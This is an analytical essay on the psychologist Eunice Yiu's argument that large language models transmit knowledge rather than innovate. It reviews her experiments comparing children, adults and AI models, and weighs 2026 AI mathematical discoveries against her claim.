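# Eunice Yiu on what current AI lacks and what its capabilities imply

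## What Yiu says current AI lacks

Eunice Yiu is a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who compares how children and AI systems learn. She did her doctorate under Alison Gopnik, who has long argued that small children learn much as scientists do, and is now a postdoctoral scholar in Berkeley's psychology department and its AI research lab. Her website says she studies how humans and AI systems "build, generalize, and update models of the world". Her fullest statement of what AI lacks is *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), written with Gopnik and Eliza Kosoy, a fellow doctoral student. They argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a powerful way to pass on what people already know, but that more text and images may not be enough for them to make discoveries.

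The core of this argument comes from Gopnik, who made it a year earlier. In the summer of 2022, a Google engineer said that the company's language model LaMDA had become sentient. In *What AI Still Doesn't Know How to Do*, an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, Gopnik (2022) replied that people were arguing about the wrong thing. She wrote that such models are "neither truly intelligent agents nor deceptively dumb" (reprinted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). She saw them as cultural technologies, which store, organise and pass on what people know, as writing, print, libraries and search engines do. On this view, asking whether GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, knows about the world is like asking whether the university library does.

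That autumn she added an example in a column for the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence* (2022). A colleague's four-year-old looked up at Berkeley's clock tower, wondered why the clock was so high, and decided that someone had put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. GPT-3's answer to the same question was that the clock is there to tell the time. The boy was presumably wrong, but he came up with his explanation himself, while the model gave the answer most people would give, which is what its training rewards.

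Gopnik credits print with helping to bring about the industrial revolution and liberal democracy, so the label "cultural technology" is not dismissive. But it covers language, the printing press and Google search, so applying it to a technology doesn't establish what that technology can or can't do. Henry Farrell, who later wrote a paper on the idea with Gopnik, conceded in Digital Humanities Now's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* that the view in its general form is "still too broad". The 2023 paper's argument rests mainly on two contrasts, between transmission and truth and between imitation and innovation.

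### Transmission and truth

Developers train an LLM on a very large body of human writing. They give the model the beginning of a passage, and it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training program compares these probabilities with what the writer put next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the writer's choice more probable. After billions of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Usually, people then rate the model's answers, and developers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rated well.

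Prediction training scores a model on how well it predicts what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Where a million people have written down the same mistake, a model that repeats it scores better than one that corrects it.

Yiu and her co-authors call this transmission, meaning that a representation is passed on faithfully whether or not it matches the world. They contrast it with truth-seeking processes such as perception, causal inference and theory-building, which try to solve what psychologists call the inverse problem: working out the structure of the world from the data it produces. The visual system, for example, has to work out which solid objects are present, and how far away they are, from the flat, shifting images that reach the eye. Many arrangements of objects could have produced the same images, so any solution is a guess that another look can correct. Scientific theories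 are also guesses of this kind, though further removed from the data, and new evidence can overturn them.

People do a lot of transmitting too. If an adult shows a child how to open a box and includes a pointless tap on the lid, the child will often copy the tap. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and adults do it as well. It is a sensible way to learn a complicated skill from someone who knows better, but the learner doesn't find out which steps are necessary and so is stuck when the box changes. Yiu and colleagues also cite experiments in which children copied what an adult meant to do and left out the failed attempts and useless steps. People therefore combine transmission with truth-seeking, whereas the claim about LLMs is that their training supplies only transmission.

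This is why Yiu and her coauthors consider "hallucination", the usual word for an LLM's confident false statements, misleading. The word suggests that the system can normally tell true from false and has made a mistake, but they write that LLMs don't make that distinction in the first place.

The claim that LLMs have no distinction between true and false is stronger than the rest of the paper supports. Just before making it, Yiu and her coauthors grant that developers have trained LLMs to estimate how likely their own claims are to be valid, and a system that can do this has some means of sorting true from false. They respond that the model's output probabilities combine epistemic uncertainty, which more data would resolve, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the event itself. A model might give "heads" a probability of one half because coins are fair or because it has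 no information either way, and the number would be the same. This is a real defect, but a much smaller one than having no distinction between true and false.

### Imitation and innovation

The paper uses "imitation" to mean much more than copying. The term covers all reuse and generalisation within what is already known, which the paper compares to interpolation, or filling in between known points. A Wikipedia entry counts as imitation even though it contains text that none of its editors could have written alone. Innovation is more like extrapolation, in that it produces knowledge or skill beyond what anyone has observed or passed on.

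Yiu and her coauthors use a ladder as their example of something in between. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one, even without having seen anyone use it that way. They grant that this is "a kind of innovation", but a modest one because it only extends a familiar action, whereas striking innovations require more.

The paper offers no measure of how far a conclusion must lie from recorded knowledge before it counts as going beyond that knowledge rather than interpolating within it. With material as varied as human writing, the two are not easy to tell apart. Suppose one medical journal reports that a certain oil thins the blood, and another, with different readers, reports that patients with a certain disease have blood that is too thick. Nobody has tried the oil on the disease. A reader who puts the two reports together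 could hypothesize that the oil would help these patients. The hypothesis is new and might cure people, but it follows from recorded knowledge by ordinary steps, so it is unclear whether it counts as interpolation.

Yiu and her coauthors partly admit this. They note that a pupil who answers an exam question well may be recalling a lesson with small adjustments or may have knowledge that would support new predictions, and that you can't tell which from the answer alone. So they set problems where handed-down knowledge is little help, involving unusual tools and an invented machine. The children did better on these problems than the LLMs of 2023.

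### The argument and its weak points

The argument starts from the undisputed fact that LLMs learn from what people have recorded. In a later paper, *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), Yiu, Gopnik and two computer scientists, Kelsey Allen and Shiry Ginosar, suggest that a model might therefore predict that the words "fire" and "smoke" go together "without any conception that fire causes smoke". But people also write down what happened when they put the fire out, opened the flue or burned damp wood. The record therefore includes the results of interventions, which are the raw material of causal knowledge.

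How much of the world a learner can recover from words alone was an open question in 2023. In the preprint *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) set research on how much meaning lies in the distribution of words beside research that ties meaning to perception and movement. They proposed using LLMs to find out how much can be learned from text. They were surprised that LLMs produce accurate syntax and cope with some figurative language, which means that patterns in text must be enough for these abilities.

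The authors then claim that nothing in the training of LLMs is designed to do what perception or causal inference does. This is right as a description of next-word prediction, but it doesn't follow that the resulting model is insensitive to what is true. Prediction is often easiest for a system that gets the facts right. For example, the most reliable way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to do the sum.

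LLMs are also trained on objectives other than prediction. One is human ratings, but Yiu and her coauthors are unimpressed by them. They say that ratings may be one more channel of cultural transmission, that they may simply edit out the most obvious errors, and that outsiders know very little about them. That seems a fair reply for ratings, since raters can reward only what already looks good to them. It is a much weaker reply to reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model when its code passes the tests or its proof checks, because that reward depends on the outcome rather than on anyone's opinion. The 2023 paper doesn't discuss this method, which was not yet widely used on LLMs.

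The paper gives a strong and a weak answer to what innovation needs if the record isn't enough. I think most of the later dispute depends on the difference between them.

 

Yiu and her coauthors write in one sentence that innovation produces new knowledge "through contact with a changing world". By that definition, a system that has only text cannot innovate. Two paragraphs later, they allow that the inferences involved may start from existing causal models and arrive at possibilities very unlike anything observed before. Such inferences don't require eyes or hands. Mathematicians work this way, and so does the reader of the two medical journals. If the weaker wording is right, recombining recorded knowledge can sometimes yield a discovery, and we would have to measure how far an LLM's inferences reach.

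Yiu and her co-authors conclude that scale alone won't supply what is missing. Other researchers had pointed to the steady improvement of models with size. Yiu and her co-authors answer that a child doesn't get better at dealing with the world by increasing its brain capacity, and they ask whether building the tallest tower is the best way to reach the moon. The analogy illustrates the claim well but isn't evidence for it, since it assumes that making models bigger won't lead them to discovery. The conclusion is also narrower than the analogy suggests, because it concerns only more of the same data under the same objective. It leaves open what a system that explores could do.

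### How firmly they say it

In the abstract, the authors say only that machines "may need more than large-scale language and image data", and the title ends in "(yet)", which can be read in several ways. They want to know which abilities come from which data and learning methods, and they say they are not offering a "gotcha" test of whether LLMs are intelligent.

The authors also do not say that all AI lacks truth-seeking. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system acts, uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results, and chooses further actions accordingly. The authors accept that such systems solve "something similar to an inverse problem", and they say much the same of some robots and of programs built for causal inference. But they found the existing systems very limited. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms compared poorly with children even after training on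 every kind of rule the test machine could follow.

Yiu was blunter when speaking for herself. In an interview for a December 2023 press statement from the Association for Psychological Science, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, she said that AI can help to transmit what is already known, "but it is not an innovator". She was now talking about AI in general rather than LLMs, and the paper's "may need more" had become "cannot". The models, she said, cannot change, evaluate or improve on conventional wisdom "in the way a young human can". The comparison with a young human qualifies the claim, and the paper also ends with the remark that LLMs "are not innovators themselves", so she wasn't departing from it entirely. She added that AI was still in its early days and that designers might make more progress by borrowing from children's curiosity. Still, the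 experiments tested particular models, so they support the paper's cautious wording much better than a claim about AI in general.

### Curiosity and control

The 2023 paper describes children as "curious, active, self-supervised, and intrinsically motivated". The term "self-supervised" is confusing here because machine learning researchers also use it for next-word prediction. An LLM trained this way gets whatever text the training program feeds it, whereas a toddler chooses what to learn from, dropping the spoon to see what happens and then trying the cup. Choosing seems to matter for adults too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) found that people worked out causes best when they chose their own tests and saw the results.

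Intrinsic motivation means exploring for its own sake, without an outside reward. Building it into a machine, or testing for it in a child, requires specifying what the explorer seeks. Novelty and information are the obvious candidates, but they run into what researchers call the noisy TV problem. A system rewarded for new information will watch a screen of static forever, because static is always new.

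The 2025 paper therefore turns to empowerment, a measure that the computer scientist Daniel Polani and colleagues devised in the 2000s. Roughly, it is how much a learner's actions control what happens. The quantity behind it is the mutual information between actions and outcomes:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, before one knows the action, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A learner scores highly when its actions lead to many different outcomes and each action reliably leads to its own outcome. A light switch offers one bit, and a dimmer dial with eight distinct settings offers three. A dial that sets the brightness at random offers none, because knowing how the dial was turned doesn't help predict the brightness.

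Yiu and colleagues connect this with a standard philosophical account of causation, on which X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. A learner seeking control will therefore discover causes, and a better causal model will give it more control. The researchers grant that nobody has yet combined the two ideas in one formal theory, but they point to evidence from the 1970s. The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied ribbons from crib mobiles to the feet of three-month-olds, who soon kicked to make the mobiles move. In experiments like this, babies kept going even when they barely glanced at the result. They smiled and cooed when the effect depended on them, but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

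In a more systematic test, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults saw three "star machines" on a screen. A star dropped into a slot came out as another star. One machine produced the same size from every slot. Another matched size to slot, so the big slot gave a big star and the small slot a small one. The third produced sizes at random. By the formula, the matched machine offers about 1.6 bits of control over size and the other two offer none. After watching 27 outcomes, participants had to choose a machine and a slot to make new things themselves.

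| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small star, using a new slot | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| Hats in three sizes | 56% | 87% | 8% to 42%, depending on the hat and the group |
| Dim light bulb (brightness in place of size) | 48% | 69% | 17% |

Both groups beat chance, though fewer than half of the children succeeded with the extra-small star. Few people relied on the random machine, though it could have produced any of the usual sizes by luck. Participants then said which machine they would keep for work, meaning making new things, and which for play. For work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults kept the matched machine, while 20% of the children and about 7% of the adults kept the random one. (The paper gives 66.7% for the adults who kept the random machine, evidently an error, because the adult shares would then exceed 100%.) For play, 59% of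 the adults still chose the matched machine, but the children split about evenly among all three.

The children showed no preference for control when asked about play, which is awkward for the theory because that question comes closest to testing for an intrinsic motive. Neither the making tasks nor the question about work can reveal one, since anyone with an order to fill will choose the machine they can control, whether or not they value control for its own sake. Based on the children's greater use of the random machine in the making tasks, the authors suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain. They also mention that it may just be noise.

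A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, tested whether people can find the controllable feature when several features vary at once. On one machine, the slot determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot determined brightness while size varied at random. This time the participants placed 18 stars in the slots themselves. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of the children and 63% of the adults picked the right slot on the right machine. For an extra-bright star, 42% of the children and 70% of the adults did. The chance of guessing correctly was one in eight. Many children can therefore detect which part of a machine their actions control, which they would need to do before they could seek control. Neither study included an AI system, and the paper's remarks on the weak causal learning of LLMs rest on other research.

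Empowerment originated in computer science, and engineers are already building with it. In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) reward artificial agents for control over their surroundings while the agents learn the causal structure of those surroundings, reasoning that each should help the other. Yiu has a similar project that trains vision-language models through repeated feedback in simulated environments, to see how they learn to use tools and how their progress compares with a child's.

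## The experiments with children, adults and AI models

### New uses for familiar objects

The 2023 paper already included an experiment on tool use. Yiu and colleagues asked people and LLMs how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler won't help here, whereas tracing around the bottom of the teapot will. The stove is unrelated to compasses and no use for drawing a circle.

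Each set of objects came with two questions. The imitation question was which of the three goes best with a compass. Anyone who knows which things people mention together can pick the right answer, the ruler. The innovation question was which one to use to draw the circle. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five LLMs. The children saw animations of the scene, while the LLMs got only text. The models' answers sometimes changed with the order of the options, so the researchers gave them every problem in all six orders and averaged the scores.

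| | Imitation question | Innovation question |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model did worse on the innovation question, as Yiu and her co-authors had predicted. Text-davinci-003 scored 8.9%, below the 33% that guessing would give, as one would expect of a system that goes by association and keeps picking the ruler. But OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after text-davinci-003, and it scored 67 points higher. The researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the images in GPT-4's training or from human ratings of its answers. A jump that large between two models from one company makes it hard to treat any of these scores as the limit of what LLMs can learn.

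GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 points. The standard errors were 3.2 points for the children and 4.3 for GPT-4, which gives the gap a standard error of about 5.3, so it could easily be chance. This calculation is rough because it treats the two sets of scores as independent, although both come from the same problems. The 20-point gap between GPT-4 and the adults is much less likely to be chance. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, add that the children trailed the adults by 10.5 points, an even larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and the children, yet Yiu and her co-authors didn't conclude that children struggle with tool innovation.

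Newer models have replaced all five of these, and Gjerde and colleagues later ran a similar test. They wrote 20 new problems, so that none could have been in any model's training data, and added a second tempting wrong answer to each. For example, someone who has to hammer in a nail without a hammer should choose a saucepan over a screwdriver. A hundred British adults scored about 86%. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower when the researchers asked only for its choice, but reached 85% when they asked it to assess each object first. GPT-3.5 scored far lower with either prompt.

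In a second experiment, the researchers added five more objects to each problem. People and models did worse, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well above chance. Gjerde and colleagues didn't test children, but the children in the 2023 study scored below adults, so a model that matches adults on problems like these has probably closed most of the original gap.

### Visual analogies

A learner might solve the teapot problem from words alone, since people have written a good deal about the shapes of teapots. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) used pictures instead. Each puzzle shows an everyday object before and after a change, which may be in colour, size or number, or may be a rotation or reflection. The solver then sees a new object and picks which of three pictures shows it after the same change. If a toy has turned upside down, the right picture shows the new object upside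 down as well.

Before picking a picture, the solver answers a multiple-choice question about what kind of thing changed and, if that answer is right, another about exactly how it changed. These questions help show whether a model failed to see the change, saw it but didn't work out the rule, or knew the rule but couldn't apply it. Guessing gives 25% on the first question and 33% on both the second question and the picture choice.

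The researchers gave ten puzzles each to 42 children aged three to five. 250 adults covered the full set of 1,400 between them, with several adults on every puzzle. The adults were nearly perfect. The children were well above chance on the questions about the change and could apply it to new objects, though they found rotation somewhat harder than the rest. Four models did the full set: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V and the open models LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. They were good at identifying what kind of thing had changed, and three of them beat the children at this for colour and rotation. They were worse at specifying the change and worse still at applying it. The best model, o1, fell below the children on number and reflection.

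Even when told the right rule, the models still failed to apply it to the new object on puzzles about number, rotation and reflection. This result is better evidence for Yiu's view than the tool study, because it separates stating a rule from using it. However, o1 tended to make mistakes on the same puzzles as the children, and on the ones that took adults longest, so at least some of its difficulty was with puzzles that are hard for people too.

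Yiu and colleagues took the results to show the limits of training mainly on flat images and text. But the newest of the four models, o1, dates from December 2024, so we can't infer from the scores how current models would do.

### Learning from someone else's experiments

The blicket detector comes closer to what Yiu means by discovery. The machine lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough, while under a conjunctive rule, all of them must be on the machine together. Gopnik and the psychologist David Sobel introduced the machine in 2000 and used a made-up word for the objects so that children couldn't rely on anything they had heard before.

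In experiments that Yiu and colleagues described in 2023, four-year-olds played freely with a virtual version of the machine and worked out which blocks were blickets and what kind of rule it followed. The researchers then described each of the children's tests in words to LLMs, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, saying which blocks had gone on the machine and whether it had lit up. They asked the models questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models failed to find the rule.

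This showed that the LLMs of 2023 were poor at drawing conclusions from evidence. It couldn't show whether they could explore, because none of them chose its own tests. That also gave the children an advantage, since people, too, learn less from tests they didn't choose. In the 2026 study by Samiei and colleagues, 69% of adults who ran their own tests on a conjunctive machine identified the right objects, compared with 45% of adults who watched the same tests without choosing them.

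Another problem was test contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes material about the test. By 2023, "blicket" had appeared in two decades of published psychology, and some models cited the researchers' own papers as the source of their answers. A model trained on descriptions of an experiment may score well without doing the reasoning being tested. It may also lose points by giving the published answer to a version with different objects.

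Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) tried to get around this in *Comparing Machines and Children*, where they gave LaMDA text versions of twelve classic experiments from child psychology. (Yiu is not an author, though Gopnik is.) The researchers changed names, objects and colours, and replaced "blicket" with "zerpda". They ran each experiment ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant doing as well as a child. LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding, 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe) and 1.34 on causal reasoning. When asked which objects were zerpdas, it confidently named a bright blue wig.

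In another task, LaMDA had to work out how the gears in a machine drove one another. It scored 3.42 when one gear pushed the other, but 2.02 when the two had to push together. Children accepted either arrangement if the evidence supported it. Kosoy and colleagues suggested that LaMDA was relying on the kinds of causal relationship most common in text, and that causal learning may need exploration of the real world. The results fit this idea, but they come from a single model that wasn't the latest version of LaMDA. Telling whether the weakness came from learning from text or from being an early LLM would require testing better models and giving them a chance to explore.

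### Letting the models experiment

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs that chance in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. They turned the blicket detector into a text game in which a model puts objects on the machine or takes them off, sees what happens, and answers questions at the end. The models reliably found disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, even when the evidence for them was as good or better. This held across model families, model sizes and several prompting styles.

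Adults show a similar bias when they watch someone else's demonstration, while preschoolers more readily accept a conjunctive rule. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models' conclusions resembled those of adults rather than children, and suggested that the models may have picked up the bias from their training data. If so, the bias is a good example of transmission in Yiu's sense, since the models acquired a bad habit from people.

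But the researchers largely removed the bias without retraining the model. They had it list many different hypotheses, gave each the same weight, and told it to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones. So these models could do most of the reasoning the task requires, but didn't organise it well unless someone gave them a procedure.

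Even for a learner with no bias, the obvious way of testing works badly on conjunctive rules. One can see this by measuring information gain, or how far a test narrows down the possibilities:

information gain = log₂(hypotheses before the test ÷ hypotheses after it)

If there are four objects and any of them may be causal, there are 16 possible sets of causal objects. Each set can go with either rule, which makes 32 hypotheses. Assume that a machine with no causal objects never switches on. With only object A on it, the machine will switch on under the eight disjunctive hypotheses that include A and the one conjunctive hypothesis in which A is the only causal object. If it switches on, 9 hypotheses remain and the test yields 1.83 bits. If it stays off, 23 remain and the test yields only 0.48 bits.

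When two objects are causal and the rule is conjunctive, no single object will switch the machine on. A learner who tests each of the four objects alone still has 13 hypotheses left and has gained 1.3 of the 5 bits needed to find the answer. The same four tests leave exactly one hypothesis if the rule is disjunctive. The learner can also find the conjunctive pair in four tests by putting three objects on at a time and leaving out a different one each time, because the machine stays off whenever a causal object is missing. But this works badly if the rule is disjunctive, and the learner doesn't know the rule in advance.

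Samiei and colleagues used a four-object machine of this kind to compare adults with LLMs. Yiu is joint first author, Gopnik is a co-author, and GX-Chen and Lin also worked on the study. The researchers called the causal objects "nexioms" to avoid a word that had been used before, and didn't tell participants about the two possible rules until the testing was over. The 306 adults were split into three equal groups. One group chose its own tests, and another watched those tests. People in the third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, which seems to have been worse than just watching. Only 12% of this third group identified the right objects under the conjunctive rule.

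Six LLMs also chose their own tests, with 24 runs under each rule. Success in the table below means finding both the right objects and the right rule.

| | Conjunctive successes | Disjunctive successes | Average tests in successful conjunctive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
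| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 found the conjunctive answer in 92% of its 24 runs, compared with 67% for the adults. The runs were four attempts at each of six arrangements of the objects, on settings that minimize randomness in the model's answers, so they are weaker evidence than results from 24 different people would be. Still, these results give no sign that GPT-5 did worse than an ordinary adult. The other five models all found the conjunctive answer less often than the adults did, most of them much less often.

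Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models "generally remain below top human performance" on conjunctive rules. They chose the "top human" participants for having completely correct answers, so no model could have beaten that group on accuracy. Their table of successful runs includes six of these participants for each rule.

They also stress that many of the models explored less efficiently than people. This is fair for some models, and the six top adults needed only 8.5 tests on average. But GPT-5 used slightly fewer tests than the typical successful adult. A low count also isn't always a good sign. Adults on the conjunctive machine averaged 9.6 tests overall and 11.2 when they succeeded, so those who failed averaged only about six, and many of them probably stopped too soon.

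The study included no children. Its only figures for them come from earlier work in which they watched a demonstration, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would beat a four-year-old who was free to play with the machine. That matters because Yiu's claim was about what children can do, and adults may be easier to beat than children on conjunctive rules.

There is other evidence that LLMs choose their tests badly. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave people in 1960. The solver sees 2, 4, 6 and has to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Many people suspect something like "even numbers going up by two" and propose 8, 10, 12. That triple also fits the real rule, which is any three increasing numbers, so it can't show them that their guess is wrong. Only six of Wason's 29 participants were right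 the first time they announced a rule.

The eleven LLMs in the new study, which used a wider set of rules, also mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, an inefficient way of exploring that is familiar from people. Their success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Prompting them to try opposites helped, both here and on a blicket task, where it raised the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B from 57% to 86%.

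The standard blicket task is now too easy for some models. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own tests and found the right objects and the right rule every time. They had told it which two kinds of rule were possible, which made the task easier than the one in the nexiom study.

They then made the machine switch to a new rule, without warning, after three successful activations. The model worked out the new rule in 79 of the 81 runs in which it saw at least one result from after the switch. Most of its other mistakes came from answering just as the rule changed, before it had seen any sign of the change. In a harder version, where the new rule required three objects together, it succeeded in 80% of the runs in which it had seen evidence of the switch. It also had trouble with a machine that worked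 only 70% of the time, and the software that Alderete and colleagues built to guide its exploration made no reliable difference there.

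## Whether AI progress since 2023 refutes the claim

In 2026, systems built on LLMs solved hundreds of mathematical problems, a few of them famous, that people had failed to solve. These results are a much harder test of Yiu's view than finding nexioms or drawing a circle with a teapot. Whether they refute it depends on what the 2023 paper claimed, and the "(yet)" at the end of its title allows three readings.

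### What "(yet)" could mean

On the narrowest reading, the paper reports only that the models of 2023 couldn't innovate. The experiments support this for the tasks that Yiu and colleagues set. Discoveries by later models can't count against it, but a flaw in the experiments could. Gjerde and colleagues got much better answers from GPT-4o just by changing the prompt, so the 2023 models might also have done better with other prompts.

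On the broadest reading, the claim is that no system built on an LLM can ever innovate, whatever else it includes. A single clear discovery by such a system would refute this. The paper doesn't support this reading, since the word "Yet" in the paper's title suggests that the limit could be overcome, and Yiu and her co-authors allow that reinforcement learning systems can do something like truth-seeking. Yiu's remark to the press two months later, that AI "is not an innovator", comes closer to the broad reading.

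The best reading of the text is that training on human text and images isn't enough by itself. After the tool experiment, for example, Yiu and colleagues write that learning from large amounts of language "may not be sufficient" for tool innovation. Refuting this would require a discovery by a model trained only on human text and images, with no reward for getting results.

### What AI systems found in 2026

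The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a good case to examine because people contributed so little to it. The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and holds if at least one of them has its specified value. The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions.

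A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Researchers then used this assumption to show that many other problems are hard.

On October 16, 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic found an algorithm that beats every such bound. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced 14 million tokens (pieces of text) and had no human input while finding the core algorithm. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and minor factors, it is

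2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

The exponent is thus smaller than n by a factor of √(log n) / log log n. This factor grows without limit, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but so slowly that it is still below 1.5 for a million variables. Nobody will use the algorithm to solve 3-SAT in practice. Both companies' proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

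The result was certainly new, but it is harder to judge whether the method was. Anthropic's references range from satisfiability to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, so the algorithm may combine tools from distant fields, though a reference list doesn't show which tools a proof needs. Two companies' models reached the result at about the same time, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests the necessary ideas were close to the existing literature, although complexity theorists had been reading that literature for 27 years without finding the algorithm.

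OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, announced the company's own refutation and a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. This conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus when one averages over time. Mathematicians already knew that a proof would settle other central questions, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. People had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension. OpenAI's model found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day. The company calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

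The unique games conjecture is the more interesting case to examine for signs of a new idea. It implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is intractable. OpenAI included a proof among the 372 results it released on October 6. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area depend on special codes, and researchers had relied on two called the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz found neither in the new proof and wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", which she called "alien craziness". She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. This was one expert's impression on the first night, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model only fills gaps between known ideas.

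Roman Sauer's reaction suggests the opposite. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a trick of his that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". This is recombination, yet Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also says mathematicians are supposed to have only a few tricks each, which they apply repeatedly. If reusing a trick on a distant problem counts as imitation, so does much of the best human mathematics.

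The most famous result of the year is weaker evidence against Yiu. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes the proof as the work of a mathematician who had Claude's help. People also make discoveries with the help of libraries, so the result is consistent with the cultural-technology view.

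The number of results matters because a few could be luck. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any earlier year was four. AI solved some of the 32 alone, and people solved others with heavy AI help.

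Only a minority of the AI results were counterexamples, which can come from a large search without much insight. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share in the October 6 release, at 78 of 372.

### The case against Yiu's view

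These writers were discussing mathematics rather than Yiu's paper, but their evidence is a strong argument against it. The solutions weren't in any existing text, so the models can't have passed them on. Some also went against expert opinion. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed the unitary synthesis problem, a question about quantum computers. Aaronson writes that the model's answer was positive, while most of the field had expected a negative one. A system that reflects its sources should tend to agree with the views in them.

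People also did not steer the models through most of this work. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the October 6 results came from one agent and one prompt.

AI systems now also correct errors in the literature they learned from. Yiu said in 2023 that they couldn't evaluate or improve on conventional wisdom as a young human can. In the autumn of 2026, the startup Axiom Math used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, into a form that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers while doing so. The errors were minor, but finding mistakes that referees and readers had accepted for years is a good example of checking whether a claim is true instead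 of just repeating it.

I think this refutes the claim that no system built on an LLM can innovate. One could defend the claim by requiring that innovation involve "contact with a changing world", in the paper's phrase, but then people who prove theorems wouldn't be innovating either.

### How a defender could reply

The best reply is that imitation alone didn't produce these results. Developers reward reasoning models for correct answers, working code and valid proofs, and they almost certainly trained the internal models behind the autumn results the same way. If so, the results don't refute the claim that human text isn't enough. The 2023 paper had already allowed for reinforcement learning, so this reply wasn't invented afterwards to save the claim.

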